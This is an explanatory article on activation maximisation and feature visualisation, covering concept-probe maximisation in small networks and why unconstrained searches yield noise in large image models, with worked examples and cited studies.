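# Generating inputs that show what large image and language models have learned

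## What it means to show a learned concept as an input

A neural network trained on images or text learns to respond to properties of its inputs that no programmer specified, such as the texture of fur, the shape of a dog's face or the language of a sentence. Such a property is a concept if people can name or recognise it, and interpretability researchers try to find out which concepts a network represents and where. One family of methods does this by producing inputs. A researcher picks a single number that the network computes while processing an input, called the target, and searches for an image or a text that makes it high. If the target rises for pictures of stripes and for little else, the researcher has reason to think that this part of the network represents stripes. Searching for an input that makes the target as large as possible is called activation maximisation. It is usually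 called feature visualisation when the result is an image for people to interpret.

### What can serve as the target

A network is a chain of layers. The input is a list of numbers (for a photograph, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel). Each layer computes a new list from the one before it, and the last list is the output. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Each activation comes from a neuron, which *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) defines as a function σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, often one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants. After training, only the input and the activations vary.

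Many image classifiers are convolutional: each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the whole picture. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and their activations map where the filter matched. What a channel responds to depends heavily on its depth. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualised channels at successive depths of MobileNet, a small classifier, and found edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and grids in the middle, and forms like fur and eyes near the end. The last layer holds one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A search can target one neuron at one position, the average of a channel, a whole layer or a class logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly chose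 channels.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which can make a single neuron a poor target. Olah and colleagues found one in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and their existence suggests looking at combinations of neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations on a given input are a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a combination of neurons is a direction v. The dot product a·v measures how far the activations a extend along v, and it can be a target just as a single neuron's activation can.

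There are two common ways to find directions worth looking at. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from the activations. For stripes, the researcher collects activations on striped images and on random ones, then fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector perpendicular to this boundary is the concept vector for stripes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists directions of this kind that researchers have found in language models, including those for sentiment, truth and the refusal of requests.

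A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, trained without labels, that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. A penalty during training keeps most latents at zero on any one input. According to *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), latents tend to track single concepts better than neurons do. They don't come with names, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to, and inputs that activate it are the obvious place to start.

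### The search

Write f(x) for the value of the target on an input x. The general problem is to find

x* = arg max [ f(x) − λR(x) ],

where R(x) is a penalty on inputs that the researcher wants to avoid and λ sets how heavily it counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the squared length of the image as R, which stops pixel values from growing without limit. Another common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures. Penalties like these are one form of prior, the general word for whatever keeps a search near natural images or text.

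For images, calculus shows how to improve x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for every number in the input, how fast the target rises as that number increases. Gradient ascent begins with some x₀, often random noise, and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η [ ∇f(xₜ) − λ∇R(xₜ) ]

with a small step size η. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out, this closely resembles the way networks learn in the first place, except that the weights now stay frozen and the image changes.

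A unit with two inputs shows where the search ends up. Suppose the unit computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, with weights w = (3, 4). Without a limit on x there is no best input, because doubling x doubles f. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) therefore fixes the length of x. If that length is 1, f equals the length of w, which is 5, times the cosine of the angle between w and x. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the best input is w shrunk to length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8), where f is 5.

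Gradient ascent reaches the same point. At the starting point (1, 0), the target is 3. The gradient of this unit is (3, 4) everywhere, so a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to length 1 gives roughly (0.96, 0.29), where the target is 4.04. One more step brings it to 4.56, and further steps approach 5. Replacing the fixed length with Simonyan's penalty gives the same direction. The penalized target 3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²) peaks at w/(2λ), which is again (0.6, 0.8) when λ = 2.5.

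For a linear unit, then, the search only returns what the weights already show. It becomes useful deeper in the network, where the target depends on the input through several nonlinear functions and nobody can simply display the weights as a picture. There the gradient changes with the input, and the ascent may stop at a local maximum, an input that no small change can improve even though a very different input would do better. Erhan and colleagues checked for this by starting from nine random images per unit. On handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and photographic patches of 12 × 12, they were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. On patches of 20 × 20, different starts led to different patterns. In large image models, an unconstrained search tends to return noise.

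Even for a single class, the choice of target matters. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising both the class logit and the softmax probability, and only the logit gave good pictures. This might be because, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the probability of "bee" can rise when the other logits fall, without any more evidence of a bee. Olah and colleagues found the same but were less sure why, and suggested that softmax may just be harder to optimise through. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made to raise the "hartebeest" logit will probably raise the "impala" logit too, since the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what distinguishes the hartebeest. For that purpose they prefer the softmax value or its logarithm.

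The idea predates these networks. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues extended the search for such preferred stimuli to artificial neurons, in networks with three hidden layers, and named it activation maximisation. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2015 *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, described DeepDream, which amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to in ordinary photographs, filling skies with birds and half-formed animals. In 2017 Olah and colleagues combined several ways of suppressing noise and published images for every channel of GoogLeNet.

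### Finding, changing or creating an input

The objective above covers three practices, depending on R and on where the search begins. If R is zero for every picture in some collection and infinite for all others, the best input is a dataset example, a real picture found by scanning the collection. If the search begins at a particular photograph and stays near it, the result is an altered photograph. If the search begins at noise and the penalty is mild, the result is an image made from scratch. Olah and colleagues describe a similar spectrum, with dataset examples at the end where the prior is strongest.

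Scanning is the simplest of these. The researcher runs the network over a large collection, records the target for each item and keeps the highest scorers. An image gives one activation per position, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to combine these into one score per image and then take the top k. A single pass over the data can cover thousands of latents, which is why Cardoso and colleagues call dataset search effective for large surveys. Scanning also shows real inputs at every level of activation, and can reveal informative patterns over time. Molnar, in a textbook chapter on feature visualisation, describes how Karpathy and colleagues found a neuron in a text-predicting network that switched on at an opening bracket and off at the closing one. They found it by watching activations on ordinary text, whereas a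 single text that maximised the neuron could easily have failed to show it switching off.

Real pictures often contain many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit's top images all show a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from them whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The collection may hold no picture that shows one without the other. People commonly inspect the nine highest images, which may all illustrate just one of several things the unit responds to. High activations are also rare, so examples above a threshold tend to be just above it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that a slight shift of the threshold can swap many of these examples and change what the unit appears to mean.

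The meaning people see in a direction can also depend on the dataset used to find examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the top examples came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions also often yield plausible-looking sets of examples. A set of similar examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents something the network has learned.

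When an existing input is changed to raise the target, the differences between the two versions show what raised it, given everything else in the picture. Concept backpropagation applies this idea to trained probes in small networks. The explanation holds only for the chosen starting point. In the DeepDream pictures, the same procedure tended to fill horizons with towers and leaves with birds and insects. The change may also be invisible. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich" after slight changes. Such adversarial examples raise the target without showing a person anything about ostriches.

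Creating an input from noise removes the influence of any particular photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Photographs of weightlifters could not have shown whether the arms contributed to the network's dumbbell score or were just present in the picture. The noise contained no arms, so their appearance is reasonable evidence that they raised the score, perhaps because the training pictures never showed a dumbbell without an arm. Created inputs can also help answer questions for which no dataset exists, such as what would activate two neurons together.

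A generated input usually shows one extreme case of a learned concept. Olah and colleagues show a neuron whose generated image has eyes and downward curves, as if it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they added a term that pushed several generated images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better description. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Neither method would have been as convincing alone. With a strong prior, a realistic detail may come from the prior instead of the network under study. Text adds another difficulty because a prompt consists of separate words or word pieces, which a gradient step cannot change slightly.

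### Attribution and steering

Attribution begins with an existing input and marks the parts that account for the target's value. Simonyan and colleagues introduced one such method in the same paper as their class images. It uses the same gradient, that of the class score, but they compute it only once, at the given photograph, and display its size at each pixel as a saliency map, leaving the photograph unchanged. For the linear unit above, the map and the best input are the same up to scale, since the gradient is (3, 4) at every point. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so the two differ.

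An attribution map could show whether the model responds to the bird or the branch, but not whether it responds to the beak, the colour or the feathers. Fel describes this as the difference between "where" and "what", and reports that in tests with users, attribution maps helped people spot biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

Steering changes the activations and leaves the input as it is. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction at a chosen layer, replacing a with a + αv, then runs the remaining layers and observes the output. This tests what the direction does, whereas a generated input shows what activates it. The objective f(x) depends only on the layers between the input and the target, so retraining every later layer would not change x*. Steering a language model along its refusal direction can make it refuse, but does not reveal which requests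 would normally activate that direction. A prompt found by activation maximisation might reveal those requests, but would not show whether the direction affects the reply. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends describing both what activates a component and what effect it has, where possible.

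## Maximising a trained concept probe in small networks

A successful probe shows that a layer's activations carry enough information to predict a concept, but not which properties of the input the prediction depends on. In *Concept backpropagation*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) proposed finding these properties by changing an input until the probe's output reaches a chosen value, then looking at what changed. They tried this on four small networks: one for housing data, two for tiny greyscale images and one that plays chess on a 6 × 6 board. The concepts are simple enough that a person or a short program can usually check whether the changed input contains them.

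### Fitting the probe

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, calling it a concept activation vector. They used it mainly to measure how much a class depends on a concept. For zebras and stripes, the score was the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along the "striped" vector would raise the zebra logit. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they found that the dumbbell class depended more on arms than on the other concepts they tried. This agrees with the dumbbell images generated by Mordvintsev and colleagues, which included arms.

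Kim and colleagues also maximised their vectors in GoogLeNet, starting from a random image, and obtained recognisable patterns for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. Maximising a probe therefore predates concept backpropagation, which adds a particular starting input and a penalty for moving away from it.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied the probes to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. A chess concept, such as whether the player still has both bishops, can be a function that a computer evaluates on any position, so nobody has to label examples by hand. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) applied probes to chess on smaller boards, using 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions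 for each concept. The chess network used for concept backpropagation plays on one of these boards.

Write a(x) for the activations of the chosen layer on an input x. For a yes-or-no concept, the label y is 1 if x contains the concept and 0 if it does not. The probe's output is

p(x) = σ(w·a(x) + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights w and its constant b to reduce

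(p(x) − y)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

over the training examples. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the second term pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. For a concept with a numerical value, such as a ratio, the researcher leaves out the sigmoid. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and once the probe fits well its weights stay fixed too.

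### Finding the smallest change

The second loss has the input as its variable. Write x for the starting input, δ for the change and x′ for the changed input. Hammersborg and Strümke look for the δ that minimises

λ₁ |p(x′) − o| + λ₂ d(x, x′).

Here o is the desired probe output, which would naturally be 1 for a yes-or-no concept. The first term measures how far the probe's output is from o. The function d measures how far the input has moved, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. Gradient descent runs backwards from the probe through the layers below it to the input, which gives the method its name.

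The ratio of the weights determines how far the search goes. Suppose the input can move in a direction that raises the probe's output by 2 per unit of distance. With λ₁ = 1, each unit lowers the first term by 2 and raises the second by λ₂. If λ₂ is 0.1 or 0.75, each unit lowers the total, so the search continues until the output reaches o. If λ₂ is 5, moving raises the total, so the search leaves the input unchanged. In a deep network the slope varies, so the search can also stop partway, where another unit of distance would raise the output by less than λ₂/λ₁. Hammersborg and Strümke tried these three values of λ₂ on one picture of clothing and got "wildly different maximisations", so a single result reflects the researcher's choice of weights as well as the network. They suggest generating many versions with different weights, which takes little compute in networks of this size.

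What counts as a change depends on the kind of input. A row of a table is a list of numbers, so the change is simply added and its ordinary length is the distance:

x′ = x + δ, with d = ‖δ‖₂.

For images this did not work. The search found changes to the pixels that satisfied the probe but consisted largely of faint noise, a problem that the next section takes up. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore used an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks: an encoder E that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder D that rebuilds the image from it. The search changes the code:

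x′ = D(E(x) + δ), with d = ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The distance is still between the images themselves, and it isn't quite zero even when δ = 0 because the rebuilt image differs slightly from the original. The decoder acts as a prior because it tends to produce images like the ones it learned from. Later methods replace the decoder with much stronger image generators.

In chess nothing can change by a small amount. The input records for every square and every type of piece whether that piece stands there, as a 1 or a 0. The change therefore has two parts, δ⁻ for the pieces to remove and δ⁺ for the pieces to add on vacant squares:

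x′ = (x − δ⁻) + δ⁺, with d = c(x′) + ‖δ⁺‖₁ + ‖δ⁻‖₁.

The last two terms count the removed and added pieces, so moving a piece adds 2 to the distance. The first term is the output of a separate network, which Hammersborg and Strümke trained to tell legal positions from illegal ones. Because this classifier is a neural network, its gradient pushes the search towards legal positions without ruling out illegal ones. If its output lies between 0 and 1, as is usual for a classifier, illegality adds at most 1 to the distance, the same as one extra piece.

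### What the searches found

The housing network learned from an altered version of the California Housing dataset, in which each row describes a group of homes. The concept was the average number of bedrooms divided by the average number of household members. Hammersborg and Strümke list the changes for five rows, two of which show how much the results vary:

| Feature | Change in one row | Change in another row |
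|---|---|---|
| Median income | +0.013 | −0.009 |
| Median house age | +0.003 | 0.000 |
| Average rooms | −0.003 | +8.999 |
| Average bedrooms | 0.000 | +1.560 |
| Population | +0.003 | +0.121 |
| Average household members | −0.798 | −0.223 |

In the left column, the search raised the ratio in the obvious way, by lowering its denominator. The change has a length of 0.80, nearly all of it in household members.

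In the right column, bedrooms rose and household members fell, as expected, but the average number of rooms also rose by about nine units, even though it does not appear in the ratio. The length of the whole change is √(8.999² + 1.560² + 0.223² + 0.121² + 0.009²), or 9.14, and rooms make up 97% of the sum under the root. Changing a feature that had no effect on the probe would only have increased the distance, so if the search came close to a minimum, adding rooms must have raised the probe's output.

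Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that the network has probably entangled rooms with bedrooms and household size, and that it might be better to consider the three together. A researcher who saw only a good probe score could have assumed that the network represents the ratio independently of rooms.

The changes are large enough to warrant caution. The features are normalised, though the paper doesn't specify the scale. If one unit is a standard deviation, nine units would mean implausibly many rooms almost anywhere. In another of the five rows, household members fell by 17.5 units, which would very likely make the number negative. The distance measure used for tables limits only the size of a change, so the search can end at homes that couldn't exist. The network's response to those homes may have little to do with its normal use.

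The first image concept was "loopiness" in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network under study was the autoencoder itself, and the concept counted as present for 0, 6, 8 and 9, whose standard drawings contain a closed loop. Every sample reached a high probe output, but most of the results looked very different from the original digit. Because the labels depend on the digit and not on how it was drawn, a probe could learn to detect these four digits without detecting loops. Testing the probe on a 2 with a curl at its base, or a 4 with a closed top, would distinguish these possibilities, because both have a loop but a negative label.

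The second image concept was the lightness of a garment in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. This time an autoencoder supplied the code, and the probe used a layer of a separate classifier. Maximisation again succeeded for every sample.

Searches failed more often in chess than with tables or images, although most succeeded. The concept was a threatened queen (the queen of the player to move in the paper's main text, but the opponent's in a caption). One of the four examples shown is a failure. Many successful searches also changed pieces with no apparent connection to the queen. In one, White's leftmost rook and Black's leftmost knight disappeared, although the position otherwise showed the concept properly.

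Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the discrete board explains both problems, since the search has to satisfy the probe while obeying several strict rules. This is plausible because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change, and a piece can only be added or removed whole. The extra pieces are still odd, though, because each one adds to the distance, so at a true minimum every changed piece must help with either the probe or legality. One test is to reverse the change to the rook and recompute the loss. If the loss falls, the search stopped too early, and if it rises, the probe or the legality classifier depends on the rook.

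### What an unexpected change can reveal

The extra rooms could have any of three causes, and the changed input would look much the same in each case. The network may store rooms and bedrooms in the same activations, so that one cannot rise without the other. The probe's weights may include activations that have nothing to do with the ratio. Or homes with more bedrooms may have more rooms in the data, and the probe may have learned to use rooms as a stand-in even though the network stores them separately.

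A probe can give weight to irrelevant activations even when nothing else in the data correlates with the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains this with two-dimensional examples similar to the following one. Suppose that a concept adds 1 to the first of two activations and leaves the second unchanged. Each activation has independent noise with variance 1, and both also receive the same shared noise, again with variance 1. The direction of the concept is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier uses the direction (2, −1), because subtracting the second activation cancels some of the shared noise in the first. Maximising this probe would lower the second activation, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network represents the concept partly by lowering that activation.

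Pahde and colleagues recommend using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which gives (1, 0) here. In their tests with artificially inserted concepts, this direction was closer to the true one than the classifier's direction was in every layer, although the classifier's direction separated the examples better. The probe that best detects a concept may therefore be a poor one to maximise.

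Correlations in the data can be a larger problem. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found this in *Probing the Probes*, using ResNet50, a large image classifier. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. They then collected the probe's false positives, such as pictures without a horse that it classified as "horse", and trained a second probe to detect them. Although the second probe never saw an example of the concept, it classified new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

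The same researchers maximised their probes, starting from random images, and the result for "car" appeared to contain road and vegetation. These became much less prominent after the researchers removed the part of the probe's vector that it shared with the second probe. Strümke, who co-wrote the original method, also took part in this work. The 2023 paper used maximisation to learn about the network, but this work uses it to check the probe, so an unexpected road in the image is first a reason to doubt the probe.

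When a probe's output doesn't match its concept, the cause can still be the network. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, from AlphaZero's activations, and examined the positions where its errors were largest. In 12 of these positions the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search works them out separately, but AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them. The errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two programs, though McGrath and colleagues expect such cases to be exceptional.

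Several comparisons would help to separate the explanations for the extra rooms:

- Fit a probe for the same ratio directly to the six input features, as McGrath and colleagues did with chess positions. If maximising it also adds rooms, the effect does not require anything inside the network.
- Refit the original probe on homes selected so that rooms and bedrooms no longer correlate. If the extra rooms disappear, they came from the probe's data. If they remain, entanglement in the network becomes more likely.
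- Refit the probe on different samples, or with the difference of averages. Changes that appear with only some of the probes are probably errors of fitting.
- Run the same search on an untrained network. Whatever appears there as well is not something the network learned.

The last comparison matters particularly for chess because Hammersborg and Strümke could detect material advantage and available checkmates in the 6 × 6 network before training, probably because its skip connections carry the input past the intermediate layers. They also checked that probes for random labels scored about zero. The 2023 paper reports none of these comparisons for its maximised inputs, so its interpretation of the housing result remains a reasonable hypothesis.

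Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the concept. Testing that requires an intervention, and concepts are hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Removing the queen would end the threat against the queen but also put the king in check, so two concepts would change at once.

### Larger networks

Hammersborg and Strümke left state-of-the-art image classifiers and large language models to future work. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024), they next probed full-sized chess networks, without maximising the probes. The networks came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. They repeated the earlier probing of AlphaZero for eight concepts and a random control, and the results were strikingly similar.

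Hammersborg and Strümke instead trained a masking network to hide as many pieces as possible while a second network learned to reproduce Leela's move probabilities from the remaining pieces. The masks usually kept the pieces that mattered for solving a puzzle. In one mate-in-one puzzle, however, the king about to be mated received low importance, perhaps because the other pieces revealed its position. When they moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose. They also point out that adding or removing a single piece can transform a chess position, which is a problem for any method that measures the size of a change by counting pieces.

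For large classifiers, the ResNet50 work by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues comes closest, but it starts from random images and has no term for staying near an original. Other researchers start from an original image but edit it differently. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, a 2025 study of chest X-rays, adds a concept vector to an autoencoder's code or subtracts it, then decodes both versions and displays the difference, so it needs no search. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) adds noise to a photograph, then uses a generator guided towards the desired concepts to remove it. A mask protects the parts of the photograph that matter little to those concepts.

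Language models also take discrete inputs, which causes the same difficulty as with the chess network. Later sections describe searches designed for text, including some that use probe directions as targets.

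## Why unconstrained search produces noise in large image models

Hammersborg and Strümke needed an autoencoder even for tiny greyscale pictures, because changing the pixels directly produced faint noise that satisfied the probe. The same thing happens with ordinary neurons in large classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised the activations of neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 without any penalty. They easily found images with high activations, but these often resembled the starting image, and the rest contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. These results don't explain why such small changes raise the activations so much, or why the changes look like noise rather than, say, faint stripes.

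### How small changes add up

Digital photographs usually store each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that even a linear unit can respond strongly to changes of this size if it has enough inputs. Suppose the unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes each change add to the output, which rises by εmn in total.

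With weights of size 0.01 and input changes of 1/255, the output for a greyscale digit of 28 × 28 pixels (784 inputs) rises by 784 × 0.01/255, or about 0.03. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 inputs), it rises by about 5.9. If the output is a class logit and the other logits stay the same, the odds of that class increase by 3% for the digit and more than 300-fold for the photograph.

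Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half of them lower the output. Their combined effect typically has size εm√n, which is about 0.015 for the photograph, 388 times smaller than the effect of the aligned changes. A network can therefore tolerate random noise well and still be very sensitive to a pattern that looks just like it. Gradient ascent finds this pattern immediately because the gradient contains the sign of every weight.

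The example exaggerates the effect of input size, because weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs, n, grows. Programmers commonly initialise weights with a variance inversely proportional to n, which keeps activations at a similar scale from layer to layer. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the effect of aligned changes therefore grows as √n instead of n. The photograph has 192 times as many inputs as the digit, so the effect is about 14 times as large, not 192 times. If the digit network has weights of 0.01, the photograph network has weights of about 0.0007, and its output rises by 0.43.

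Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for untrained networks, including convolutional ones but not those with skip connections. To measure it in trained networks, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. The summed size of the gradient still grew roughly as √n, while accuracy stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, so the growth must come from the networks and not from harder images.

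A larger change in activation matters less if ordinary activations grow too. Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and tested it on images of handwritten 3s and 7s. They trained one linear classifier on the original 28 × 28 pixel images and another on copies enlarged to 200 × 200. To make either classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits, they had to change each pixel by about 0.16 on average, so the classifier was no easier to fool on the larger images.

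The two results probably differ because of the weights. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers had weights that looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the contributions from a digit's own pixels also added up. In a newly initialised network, the weights have random signs, so an ordinary image's contributions largely cancel. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, training that strongly penalised large gradients made the growth with input size disappear. Measurements therefore show that input size is a cause of the problem in ordinary convolutional networks, but not an inevitable one.

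The argument also depends on the network being roughly linear near the starting image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the slope changes many times within a small distance, and more often along the sensitive direction than along random ones. Even so, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues closely predicted a network's vulnerability from its gradients alone. Activation maximisation depends less on linearity because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

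### Why the changes look like noise

Searching over many pixels can still produce a meaningful image. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. A linear classifier learned weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from a black example turned the right half grey and then white, which produced a genuine member of the other class.

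One explanation for meaningless results is that training barely constrains some weights. For example, if x₂ is zero in every training image, the unit f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ would give the same outputs on those images whether its second weight were 4, −4 or 100. Among inputs of length 1 that resemble the training images, f is largest at (1, 0), where it is 3. An unconstrained search instead finds (0.6, 0.8), where f is 5, and 3.2 of that comes from x₂, which was always zero in training.

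Rapid variation from one pixel to the next plays a role like that of x₂. Photographs contain little of it, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so training may do little to limit how strongly a network responds to it. This could explain why, as Zhu and Cangelosi describe, the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies (fine detail), whereas natural images consist mostly of low ones. The account fits what researchers see, but Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers, so it remains a conjecture for deep networks.

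It would also explain adversarial examples, which the same kind of search produces when it starts from a photograph and stays very close to it. Tanay and Griffin note that the change that fools GoogLeNet is mostly fine detail that nobody can interpret. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report similar patterns from maximising concept vectors in ResNet50 without constraints, so choosing a named concept as the target does not avoid the problem. The network does respond to these patterns, but they are not faithful, because they show little about how it responds to ordinary photographs.

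### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

If noise and adversarial examples share a cause, a network that resists adversarial examples should give clearer images. Adversarial training produces such networks by choosing the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training finds the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed image. Random changes are much less effective. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% with adversarial training, whereas training with random noise left it at 86% or more.

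Engstrom and colleagues repeated their search on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, again without any penalty. This time it produced recognisable features, such as stripes. Searches on the same neuron produced the same concept from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the neuron most also showed that concept.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used class scores in the same way to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Their pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They suggest that their pictures partly act as adversarial examples for the scoring network, which would inflate their Inception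 Score. The classifier they used to generate the pictures was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju later gave a likely reason for the clearer images in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They split the gradient into a part along the directions in which real images vary and a part that leads away from real images. In the two-input example, the second part accounts for 4²/(3² + 4²), or 64%, of the squared gradient. Penalising large gradients would shrink the weight 4 to zero, since x₂ never helps with classification, but shrinking the weight 3 would make the classifier worse.

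Srinivas and colleagues measured how sensitive small ResNets are to changes along the directions in which real images vary, and to changes away from real images. They estimated those directions with an autoencoder. With little robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to changes away from real images. More robustness training reduced that sensitivity while sensitivity along the directions of real images stayed about constant, and the networks' gradients came to resemble those of an image generator. Still more training reduced both sensitivities, and the networks' accuracy and the resemblance fell. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robustness training must produce this pattern.

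Others have since tried to keep the benefit with fewer drawbacks. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller input changes, which stays accurate and can still generate images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses the gradients of a robust classifier to guide a separate generator. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit, displays the filters of an ordinary and a robust ResNet50, and the robust model's filters largely lack fine detail.

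The main drawback for interpretability is that adversarial training creates a different network. A clear image from the robust ResNet-50 shows what that network learned, but the ordinary ResNet-50 may rely on other properties of the photographs.

### Checkerboards from strided convolutions

Some of the noise comes from the layout of convolutional layers and would appear even without training. Many networks shrink the image by moving a filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once.

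The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from every filter position that covers it. If each contribution is 1, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2 along one dimension. In two dimensions these values multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much gradient as others, which produces a checkerboard. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) describes the same factor of four in image generators, where the operation runs in the forward direction, and notes that stacked layers often compound the pattern at several scales.

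This part of the explanation follows from arithmetic. It is less certain how much of the visible noise it explains in a trained network, because learned weights can strengthen or weaken the pattern.

### What changes in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. In the standard design the patches do not overlap, so every pixel belongs to exactly one patch and the uneven counting cannot occur at the input. Noise still appears, so strided convolutions cannot be its only cause.

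The amount of noise depends on which part of the transformer the search targets. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, studied ViT-B16, whose 12 blocks each contain an attention layer, which passes information between image patches, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each patch separately. Maximising the attention layer's internal numbers (its keys, queries and values) produced mostly high-frequency patterns, even with a smoothness penalty and random changes to the image at every step. The same procedure produced interpretable images for units inside the feed-forward layer.

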